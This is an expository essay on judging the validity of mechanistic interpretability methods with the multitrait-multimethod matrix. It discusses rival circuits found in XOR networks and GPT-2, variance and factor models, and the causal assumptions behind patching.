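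Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, from algorithms to places in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers but use different intermediate values. The team counted 56 such algorithms, allowing for negation and up to three levels of gates. They tested two of them against every subset of neurons and kept the matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

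| What they counted | Criterion | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Computes XOR perfectly alone | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | Gates consistent with all activity | 45,543 |
| Locations for two algorithms | Perfect interchange accuracy | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect matches, so a researcher who stopped after finding one would have met the strictest causal standard in common use but missed an equally good alternative.

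The count of 45,543 interpretations should be read with some caution because choices about separate neurons multiply. If each of the six hidden neurons could be read in three ways, one circuit would have 3⁶ = 729 interpretations. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only in parts that don't affect the answer. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove some of this excess, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one.

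The number of explanations also grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. Language models are much larger but also perform far more tasks with the same weights, so these results don't settle which effect would be stronger in them.

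The result was partial for a somewhat larger network, which tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any.

### Two circuits with 4% in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. Their search learns which connections to keep, and each circuit must do the task with all other connections set to zero. After finding a first circuit R, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections:

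penalty = (1/|E|) × the sum of σ(l_e) over every connection e in R,

where |E| is the number of connections in the network and σ(l_e) is the probability of keeping connection e. The pressure toward different circuits was therefore deliberate, unlike the instability of ordinary circuit discovery.

For indirect object identification, Chen and colleagues found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The circuits shared 96 connections, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%. On eight other tasks the similarity was 5.1 to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. Two random circuits the size of the first pair would share about 46 of GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections, so the real pair shared about twice as many as expected by chance, despite the penalty on overlap. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe such overlaps as close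 to chance.

They also ran the search 20 times for each task and found that few connections appeared in every circuit. For indirect object identification without the penalty, only 20 connections did. The overlap can be this small even when the circuits are similar, because a connection with an 80% chance of appearing in each circuit has only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20. Random circuits of this size would have no connections in common across 20 runs, so the searches did repeatedly find a small core. With the penalty, the 11 connections common to all runs gave over 90% accuracy by themselves.

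#### Does the model use both?

Chen and colleagues conclude that several circuits are active at once when the model runs normally, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that each circuit works in isolation. When they removed the first circuit from GPT-2, the rest of the network chose the right name only 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The second circuit did not simply take over, even though 93% of it remained. Either it depends heavily on the 96 connections it shares with the first circuit, or it works only when the other connections are off.

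Their smallest circuit raises a similar doubt. It has three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP block to attention head 10.7 and on to the output, and it is 86.7% accurate. In 2022, Wang and colleagues had classed this head as one that lowers the scores of the names it attends to. Nothing in the three-connection circuit directs the head's attention, so it probably attends about equally to every word. It would then lower the repeated name's score twice and the other name's score once, which is enough to favor the right answer. The full model may not use this shortcut.

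Chen and colleagues also argue that this core is dispensable. Searches that excluded it failed on the full task but succeeded when the researchers split the prompts into two sentence patterns. The correct name always comes first in one pattern and second in the other, so a circuit could choose it by position without detecting which name is repeated. The split therefore shows that circuits without the core can solve an easier task. Running the search on a GPT-2 with random weights would be a useful control, because a search over so many connections might find a working circuit in a network that had learned nothing.

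Stricter criteria reduce the variety of circuits. When the circuits Edge Pruning found for indirect object identification only had to produce the right name, the two least similar had a similarity of .064. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest similarity was .340. Some of the rival circuits therefore exist because researchers require a circuit to reproduce only one aspect of the model's behavior.

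There is also a mathematical reason to expect rival circuits. If each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the score for the right answer, a circuit's score is the sum of its connections' contributions, and there are far more possible circuits than distinguishable sums. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten connections from twenty. If the sums range from 0 to 10 and differences below .001 don't matter, there are only about 10,000 distinct scores, so many choices must share one. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for circuits with little overlap, under mild assumptions about local linearity and a clear margin between the right and wrong answers. Like the theorem about alignment maps, their result proves that such circuits exist but not that the model relies on them.

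### When two explanations count as the same

Having several valid circuits need not be a problem for every purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, a circuit that predicts or controls a model's behavior may be useful even if other circuits are also valid. But someone who removes a circuit to eliminate a dangerous ability needs to know whether another circuit can also produce it. For such cases, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules, such as requiring a causal reason for every component an explanation leaves out, or checking each explanation against several different criteria.

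The difficulty for the matrix is defining the trait. Two methods that return different working circuits fail to converge if the trait is a unique list of connections, but they might agree completely if it is an algorithm or a pattern of behavior, much as different steering vectors can have the same effect on a trait. The broader definition has some support from a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, cited by Sheng and Fu, in which algorithms and types of component persisted across training and model sizes, although the particular heads could change.

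In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) formalize this idea by treating two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. Their algorithm estimates whether two models share an interpretation without anyone having to write it down. They also derive conditions for equivalence from the similarity of the models' internal representations.

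An estimate of this kind could replace the Jaccard similarity in a matrix of circuits. The circuits that two methods find for the same task would each run as a separate model, and the matrix entry would be how close the two are to equivalent. The matrix would still need circuits for different tasks as a baseline, because two parts of the same network may have similar representations even if they compute different things.

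## The variance model and the assumptions that neural networks meet or break

A matrix can show that traits and methods both affect a set of scores, but reading it by eye doesn't tell a researcher how much each contributes. Psychologists estimate those shares with a statistical model of how a score arises. *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) sets out the usual one. For a single case, such as an attention head,

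score = constant + λT + γM + error.

T is the head's level on the trait, for example how large a part it plays in the indirect-object circuit. M is how much the method tends to overrate or underrate this head, whatever the trait. The loadings λ and γ set how strongly T and M affect the score.

Maul (2013) points out in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* that the usual name for M, "method factor", is misleading because M varies across people, not methods. For example, a factor for oral exams may be skill at oral presentation. For patching, M would be anything that makes a head score high or low on every task, such as unusually large activity.

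The constant doesn't affect correlations, so if patching overstated every head's importance by the same amount, no matrix would reveal it. Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014), in *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*, discuss the same problem in ratings of children, where teachers may be more lenient than parents even if both rank the children alike. They recommend comparing average scores too. That works for methods that use the same scale, such as two versions of patching, but not for a patching effect and a copy score, which have different units.

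### From variance shares to correlations

Suppose that every score, T and M has a variance of 1. The trait's share of the variance is then t = λ², the method's share is m = γ², and error makes up the rest. The simplest solution needs three assumptions: all scores have the same loadings, different methods have uncorrelated values of M, and no trait is correlated with any method. If the two traits correlate at c, the model predicts these correlations:

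- Same trait, different method: t, because the scores have only the trait in common.
- Different trait, same method: tc + m, because the traits overlap and the method is the same.
- Different trait, different method: tc, because only the overlap between the traits remains.

A researcher can solve these equations by hand. In invented matrix A, the three correlations were .75, .30 and .15. The trait share is therefore .75, the trait correlation is .15/.75 = .20, the method share is .30 − .15 = .15, and the error share is .10. The same steps give the results for B and C:

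| Invented matrix | Trait share | Method share | Error share | Trait correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .75 | .15 | .10 | .20 |
| B | .75 | .15 | .10 | .87 |
| C | .40 | .50 | .10 | .50 |

Matrices A and B have identical variance shares, although only A meets Campbell and Fiske's third criterion. That criterion requires t to exceed tc + m, which is the same as requiring

t(1 − c) > m.

The left side is the trait variance that the two traits do not share. In B it is only .10, less than the method share of .15, so B fails because its traits overlap, not because its methods are worse than A's. Matrix C would fail even with unrelated traits, because its method share exceeds its trait share. A researcher with matrix B should look for circuits that differ more, while one with matrix C needs better methods.

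### What a general factor could mean

These results depend heavily on the assumption that methods are uncorrelated. If the values of M for two methods correlate at d, scores from different methods also have md in common:

- Same trait, different method: t + md.
- Different trait, same method: tc + m.
- Different trait, different method: tc + md.

There are now four unknowns and only three equations. For example, a trait share of .125, a method share of .775, a trait correlation of .20 and a method correlation of .81 also fit Matrix B. Three quarters of the variance comes from the trait in the first solution, while more than three quarters comes from the method in the second, and the three correlations give no reason to prefer either solution.

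The equations still set limits. If neither c nor d is negative, the trait share can't exceed the same-trait, different-method correlation, and it can't be lower than that correlation minus the baseline. The limits for the method share follow in the same way from the different-trait, same-method correlation:

| Invented matrix | Possible trait share | Possible method share |
|---|---|---|
| A | .60–.75 | .15–.30 |
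| B | .10–.75 | .15–.80 |
| C | .20–.40 | .50–.70 |

The trait contributes more than the method throughout A's range and less throughout C's. For B, which of the two contributes more depends entirely on how much the methods overlap.

Campbell and Fiske discuss a real example of this ambiguity. H. S. Conrad measured people's knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, using both verbal and pictorial items. Scores for the same subject in different formats correlated at .56 on average. Scores for different subjects correlated at about .64 in the same format and .47 in different formats. Philip Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variance (variance that isn't random error) came from a general factor common to all four tests, 21.5% from the format, and 11.5% from the content.

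Averages from the table give almost the same figures. Dividing the baseline of .47 by the mean reliability of .77 gives 61%. The same division gives 21% for the increase from sharing a format and 12% for the increase from sharing a subject. The remaining 6% is repeatable variance specific to particular combinations of subject and format, such as electrical facts in pictures.

The general factor could reflect real knowledge, since people with experience in industrial workshops may know more about both subjects. But all four tests used multiple choice and the same kind of answer sheet, so it could also reflect motivation or test-taking skill. Campbell and Fiske said the factor could not be interpreted without more distinct methods and more independent traits. They regarded the 21.5% and 11.5% as minimum estimates, because each leaves out whatever the two formats or the two subjects share. By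 the limits above, content could account for about 12% to 72% of the systematic variance.

A general factor in a network would be just as ambiguous. Feldhus and colleagues inferred the Latent Evaluator from overlapping circuits for several judging tasks. It could be a mechanism the tasks share or a bias the methods share. Adding a task that needs no judgment and a method that uses no gradients would help distinguish the two.

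### Factor models and their failures

Researchers usually estimate the shares with confirmatory factor analysis, in which software searches for the loadings and correlations that best reproduce the matrix. The standard version gives every trait and every method its own factor and allows methods to correlate. It also allows unequal loadings, so in principle it should resolve cases like matrix B.

In practice, this model often fails. Kenny (2012), in *Multitrait Multimethod Matrix*, explains that it needs at least three traits and three methods, and even then has no unique solution if the loadings on each factor are equal or if two traits are indistinguishable. Real data usually come close to one of these conditions, so the software may find no solution or return an impossible one with a negative variance or a correlation above 1.

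Marsh and Bailey's *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data* (1991) fitted the standard model to 255 matrices from a survey of American schoolboys and 180 from simulated data. The model gave a proper solution for only 24% of the survey matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. Brannick and Spector's *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* found estimation problems in 17 of 18 published matrices. Their simulations showed that even a trivial error in specifying one parameter could stop the software from reaching a solution.

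A common alternative replaces method factors with correlated errors among scores from the same method. This correlated-error model gave proper solutions for 99% and 96% of Marsh and Bailey's two sets of matrices. But it assumes that different methods are unrelated, which Conway, Lievens and colleagues identify as its theoretical weakness in *Bias in the Correlated Uniqueness Model for MTMM Data*. If two methods share a bias, the model attributes that overlap to the traits. Activation patching and its gradient approximation would therefore appear to measure circuits better than they do.

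Another model treats one method as a reference. The trait is then whatever the reference method measures consistently, and each other method has a factor for its systematic departures from the reference. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* notes that researchers may choose the method they believe is most valid, the one with the most direct access to the trait, or the one that differs most from the others. Patching would be a natural choice for circuits because it intervenes on the network. But if a backup hides a head's contribution from patching, and weight inspection detects that contribution, the model treats weight inspection's correct result as a method effect.

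Good fit doesn't show which model is right. Kenny compares several models on data in which managers, their supervisors and their subordinates rated the managers' administration, feedback and consideration. The standard model fitted well but gave one trait a negative loading. The correlated-error model and a multiplicative model also fitted acceptably, though the multiplicative model's solution contained three impossible values. The estimated correlation between feedback and consideration was .35 in the correlated-error model and .49 in the multiplicative one.

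On the same data, the hand calculation gives results close to those of the correlated-error model. Averages from the managers' matrix give a trait correlation of .29 and a method share of .17. The model gives an average trait correlation of .28 and an average covariance of .17 between errors from the same method. Both approaches assume unrelated methods, so their agreement doesn't support that assumption, but it suggests that a researcher with a small matrix loses little by starting with averages.

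### Testing the criteria without method factors

Marsh and colleagues avoid most of these estimation problems by leaving out trait and method factors. They measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, such as three questionnaire items, and give each combination its own factor. The correlations among those factors form a matrix corrected for random error. They then test each of Campbell and Fiske's criteria by estimating a difference between average correlations and its standard error.

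Their example uses data from 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries. It covers achievement and four kinds of motivation or self-belief in five subjects, such as mathematics and physics, and treats the subjects as methods. Correlations between measures of the same trait in different subjects averaged .43, which was .28 above the baseline of .15. These correlations were only .04 higher than those between different traits in the same subject, and in mathematics there was no difference. A standard error is useful for differences this small, because a reader comparing cells by eye would struggle to tell .04 from zero.

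Marsh and colleagues also divide the variance into four parts:

| Source of variance | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General level across traits and subjects | baseline | .15 |
| Subject | .39 − .15 | .24 |
| Trait | .43 − .15 | .28 |
| Particular combination of trait and subject | 1 − .39 − .43 + .15 | .33 |

The last share would count as error in the hand calculation. Here it should mostly reflect real differences, such as a student's particular interest in biology, because the factors exclude random error. Some noise probably remains, since achievement and aspirations each had only one indicator per subject. Even so, this share is large enough to be a serious problem for models in which a score is just a trait part plus a method part.

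The indicators could be scores from three separate sets of prompts for patching, and copy scores from three lists of tokens for weight inspection. Marsh and colleagues recommend at least three indicators for each combination and more than 200 cases. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads are too few, and they have another problem that a larger network would not solve.

### Are the cases independent?

Standard errors for correlations usually assume that cases are independent. Marsh and colleagues had to account for similarities among students in the same class. Attention heads also resemble one another because they were trained together, and heads in the same layer receive the same input.

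This can make a chance correlation look convincing. Suppose that two unrelated sets of scores each have a correlation of .5 between heads in the same layer. With 12 heads per layer, the effective number of cases is roughly

144 / (1 + 11 × .5 × .5) ≈ 38.

A correlation would then have to reach about .32 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with .16 for 144 independent heads. Matrix C's same-trait correlation of .40 would still be significant, but a researcher couldn't be confident about many smaller ones. Shuffling scores only among heads in the same layer would give a fairer test than shuffling all 144.

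Extreme values can also inflate the correlation between methods. Many of a network's heads contribute little to any one task, while a few may have very large effects. Suppose 143 heads have scores that are uncorrelated between two methods, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and one more head scores 12 under both. The correlation over all 144 heads is then about .50, even though the methods agree only about that one head. A researcher should therefore plot the scores and recalculate the correlation without the largest few.

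Prompts written from the same template are not independent. Separately trained networks come closest to meeting the independence assumption, though they may share training data and an architecture.

### Do the methods have separate biases?

Researchers can't treat patching and edge attribution patching as uncorrelated, and even patching and weight inspection may share a bias toward heads with large outputs.

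Researchers can measure a suspected shared bias in a network more easily than in a person. Suppose that the size of a head's output correlates at .80 with all four sets of scores in matrix B. The correlation that remains after allowing for size is

(r − .80²) / (1 − .80²).

The same-trait correlation falls from .75 to .31, and the baseline falls from .65 to .03. Size would then explain nearly all of the apparent overlap between the two circuits, but some agreement about each circuit would remain. The third criterion would still fail, because the different-trait, same-method correlation falls only to .44, which is still above .31.

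This adjustment can discard real agreement if training gives important heads larger outputs, because output size is then partly a result of the trait. It also corrects only for biases the researcher has thought of.

### Do trait and method effects simply add?

The model gives each head one value of M for each method, so the method must overrate or underrate the head by the same amount on every task. Backup heads break this assumption. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 points to the indirect-object task, but backup heads restore 1.5 of them when a researcher patches it. The same head contributes 1.0 point to the greater-than task, where it has no backup. Patching gives the head scores of 0.5 and 1.0, which reverses the order of its actual contributions. Because patching underrates the head by 1.5 points on the first task and 0 on the second, no single value of M can correct both scores.

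The bias also depends on the trait itself, because backups can only hide a contribution that a head makes. If the most important heads are also the ones with backups, patching's error is largest where T is largest, which violates the assumption that traits and methods are uncorrelated.

An ordinary matrix would record much of this bias as error, even though it recurs on every run. Reliability can help reveal it. The variance model predicts a reliability of t + m, because repeating a method repeats its bias. In matrix A this is .90, which leaves .10 as error. If patching scores from two halves of the prompts implied a reliability of .97, only .03 of the variance would be noise, and the other .07 would be specific to particular combinations of circuit and method.

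Kenny describes a multiplicative alternative, which Campbell and O'Connell proposed after finding that method effects were not a constant addition to every correlation. In this model, a correlation is the product of how similar the traits are, how similar the methods are, and the share of variance that isn't error. With equal error shares, that last quantity, h, is

h = (same trait, different method × different trait, same method) / baseline.

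h would have to be 1.5 for matrix A and 1.4 for matrix C, but a share can't exceed 1, so neither matrix fits. Matrix B fits with h = .92, so it can't be used to distinguish additive from multiplicative effects. Kenny reports that additive models generally work better on psychological data, but that is weak guidance for networks with backups. Taking logarithms of the scores would turn products into sums, but patching scores can be zero or negative, and these have no logarithm.

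### Are the traits defined apart from the methods?

Sparse autoencoder features are hard to define apart from the method that finds them. *Position* describes experiments in which Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one, and some of the larger one's features broke down into combinations of the smaller one's. A trait defined as "feature 4,217" may therefore exist only in an autoencoder of one size. Defining the trait as "represents refusal" avoids this problem, because a researcher can also look for it with a probe.

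The division between trait and method can also be a matter of choice. Campbell and Fiske arranged an old set of 15 correlations in two ways. The correlations were among tests of social intelligence and mental alertness, each of which had parts on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. When they treated memory, comprehension and vocabulary as methods, social intelligence failed validation because its parts correlated at only .23 to .31. When they treated these as traits instead, comprehension (.48) and vocabulary (.47) showed some validity.

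Interpretability researchers face this choice with prompts. If patching finds different heads for sentences about people and sentences about companies, the wording could be distorting the measurement of one circuit, or the network could have two circuits. Marsh and colleagues' symmetrical treatment suits this case because researchers don't have to decide in advance. But on the third criterion, stronger support for one division necessarily weakens support for the other. For example, students' self-concept in mathematics correlated at .51 with their self-concept in physics and at .35 with their extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The difference of .16 supports treating self-concept as a trait and counts equally against treating mathematics as one.

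### Does each name refer to one trait?

Two circuits can share components without violating the model, because the model allows traits to correlate. If each circuit contains 20 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and they have 10 in common, the correlation between the true lists is about .42. With two perfect methods, that correlation would appear in every cell that compares the two circuits. A researcher who expected it to be zero might mistake it for a shared bias. For circuits of this size, the .87 in matrix B would require about 18 shared heads, and it would then be hard to justify giving the circuits separate names.

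The opposite problem, where one label covers two properties, is more damaging. "The indirect-object circuit" may cover both whether a head is normally used for the task and whether it is able to do the task. Patching is closer to measuring the first property, and weight inspection is closer to measuring the second. If the two properties correlate at .50 and each method's trait share is .80, the methods will correlate at only .80 × .50 = .40. Two poor measurements of one property could produce the same correlation, as in matrix C.

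Defining the trait as an algorithm doesn't guarantee a single trait either, since several algorithms can fit even a tiny network perfectly. It is safer to enter "normally used" and "able to do the task" as separate traits and measure each with at least two methods.

### What researchers can do to networks but not to people

Researchers can run the same prompts through a network under every technique, so they can fill far more cells of the matrix than psychologists usually can. Weight inspection still requires a separate test for each kind of circuit, and designing those tests is the main obstacle to building a matrix of five circuits and four methods. A larger matrix also makes the standard factor model more practical. Kenny notes that the model's estimation problems may ease with five or more traits or methods.

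Repeated measurements are also easier to keep independent with networks than with people. People remember earlier questions, and raters influence one another. In the study of clinical psychology students that Campbell and Fiske used as their best example, staff saw the students' self-ratings and the teammates' ratings before giving their own. A researcher can restore a network to exactly the same state before every test and keep one method's results from influencing the next.

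The greatest advantage of neural networks is that researchers can change them to find out why methods disagree. If they suspect that backups are hiding a head's contribution, they can hold the backups at their normal activity while patching the head. If the head's score rises, the backups had been compensating. Researchers can also change something that might bias a method without changing what the head does. A head multiplies the vectors it attends to by the product of two weight matrices, so multiplying one matrix by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves the head's output the same, provided that any bias terms are adjusted to match. If a classifier that reads the separate matrices then scores the head differently, the change must come from the method.

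Retraining a network supplies new cases, which *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) uses in a procedure with three stages: predict, intervene and validate. The example concerns simple recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and dimensions of their internal activity that don't vary with the input. Bugaud fixed the prediction in advance and tested it on 300 newly trained networks. At the chosen threshold, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and 92.0% of the true cases were identified. Altering the weights produced the predicted breakdown in all 393 tests, and the claim held in all 160 tests on networks at 12.5 times the scale.

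Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed the thresholds that Bugaud had set in advance, so the procedure does reject claims. Passing it is much stronger evidence for a mechanism than agreement between two methods on one network. But it doesn't replace the matrix, because it doesn't cross several mechanisms with several methods. Training 300 small networks is also practical, but few researchers could train 300 copies of a language model with billions of parameters.

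### Assumptions that correlations cannot supply

In *Position*, Lin and Liu argue that a causal claim needs stated identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which the data support that claim and not a rival one. For patching, they list three:

- The circuit accounts for all the causal pathways.
- Patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit.
- The measure of performance captures the behavior in question.

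They argue that researchers often report a validation score, such as faithfulness, in place of these assumptions. One of their examples comes from Makelov and colleagues, who patched what seemed to be the right direction for a feature and got the expected change in behavior. Activating a direction at right angles to it, in the same subspace, produced the same change. The first result therefore didn't show that the model normally used that direction.

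Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods. None devoted a section to identification assumptions, though six discussed some. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. The two that separated them were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so these counts don't estimate how common the practice is.

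Their larger audit is less convincing. Two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which seldom reveal whether the main text has such a section. The coders agreed only slightly better than chance on how fully papers disclosed their assumptions, with a kappa of .26. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted a validation score for an assumption, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements.

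Lin and Liu also criticize Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification too harshly when they say it doesn't engage with parallel pathways, because the circuit's backup heads are themselves a parallel pathway. It would be fairer to say that the study gave no explicit list of assumptions.

The argument doesn't depend on the audits, and the variance model has the same difficulty. Matrix B supports a trait share of .75 only if the two methods are uncorrelated, and we can't tell from its correlations whether they are. A researcher who reports a trait share should state that assumption and give the range that results from relaxing it, which for B is .10 to .75. This would satisfy Lin and Liu's request to analyze how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.

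An accurate trait share is not enough to support a causal claim. A probe and an autoencoder feature might agree closely about refusal, and hardly at all about other concepts, while both respond to information that the network never uses. Adding more probes or features to the matrix would not rule this out. Patching or steering could rule it out, but each needs its own assumptions. If patching and weight inspection agree on a head, an error specific to one method is less likely, but this doesn't establish that the head works through the proposed pathway. Testing that requires another intervention, such as blocking the pathway while leaving the head's other connections intact.
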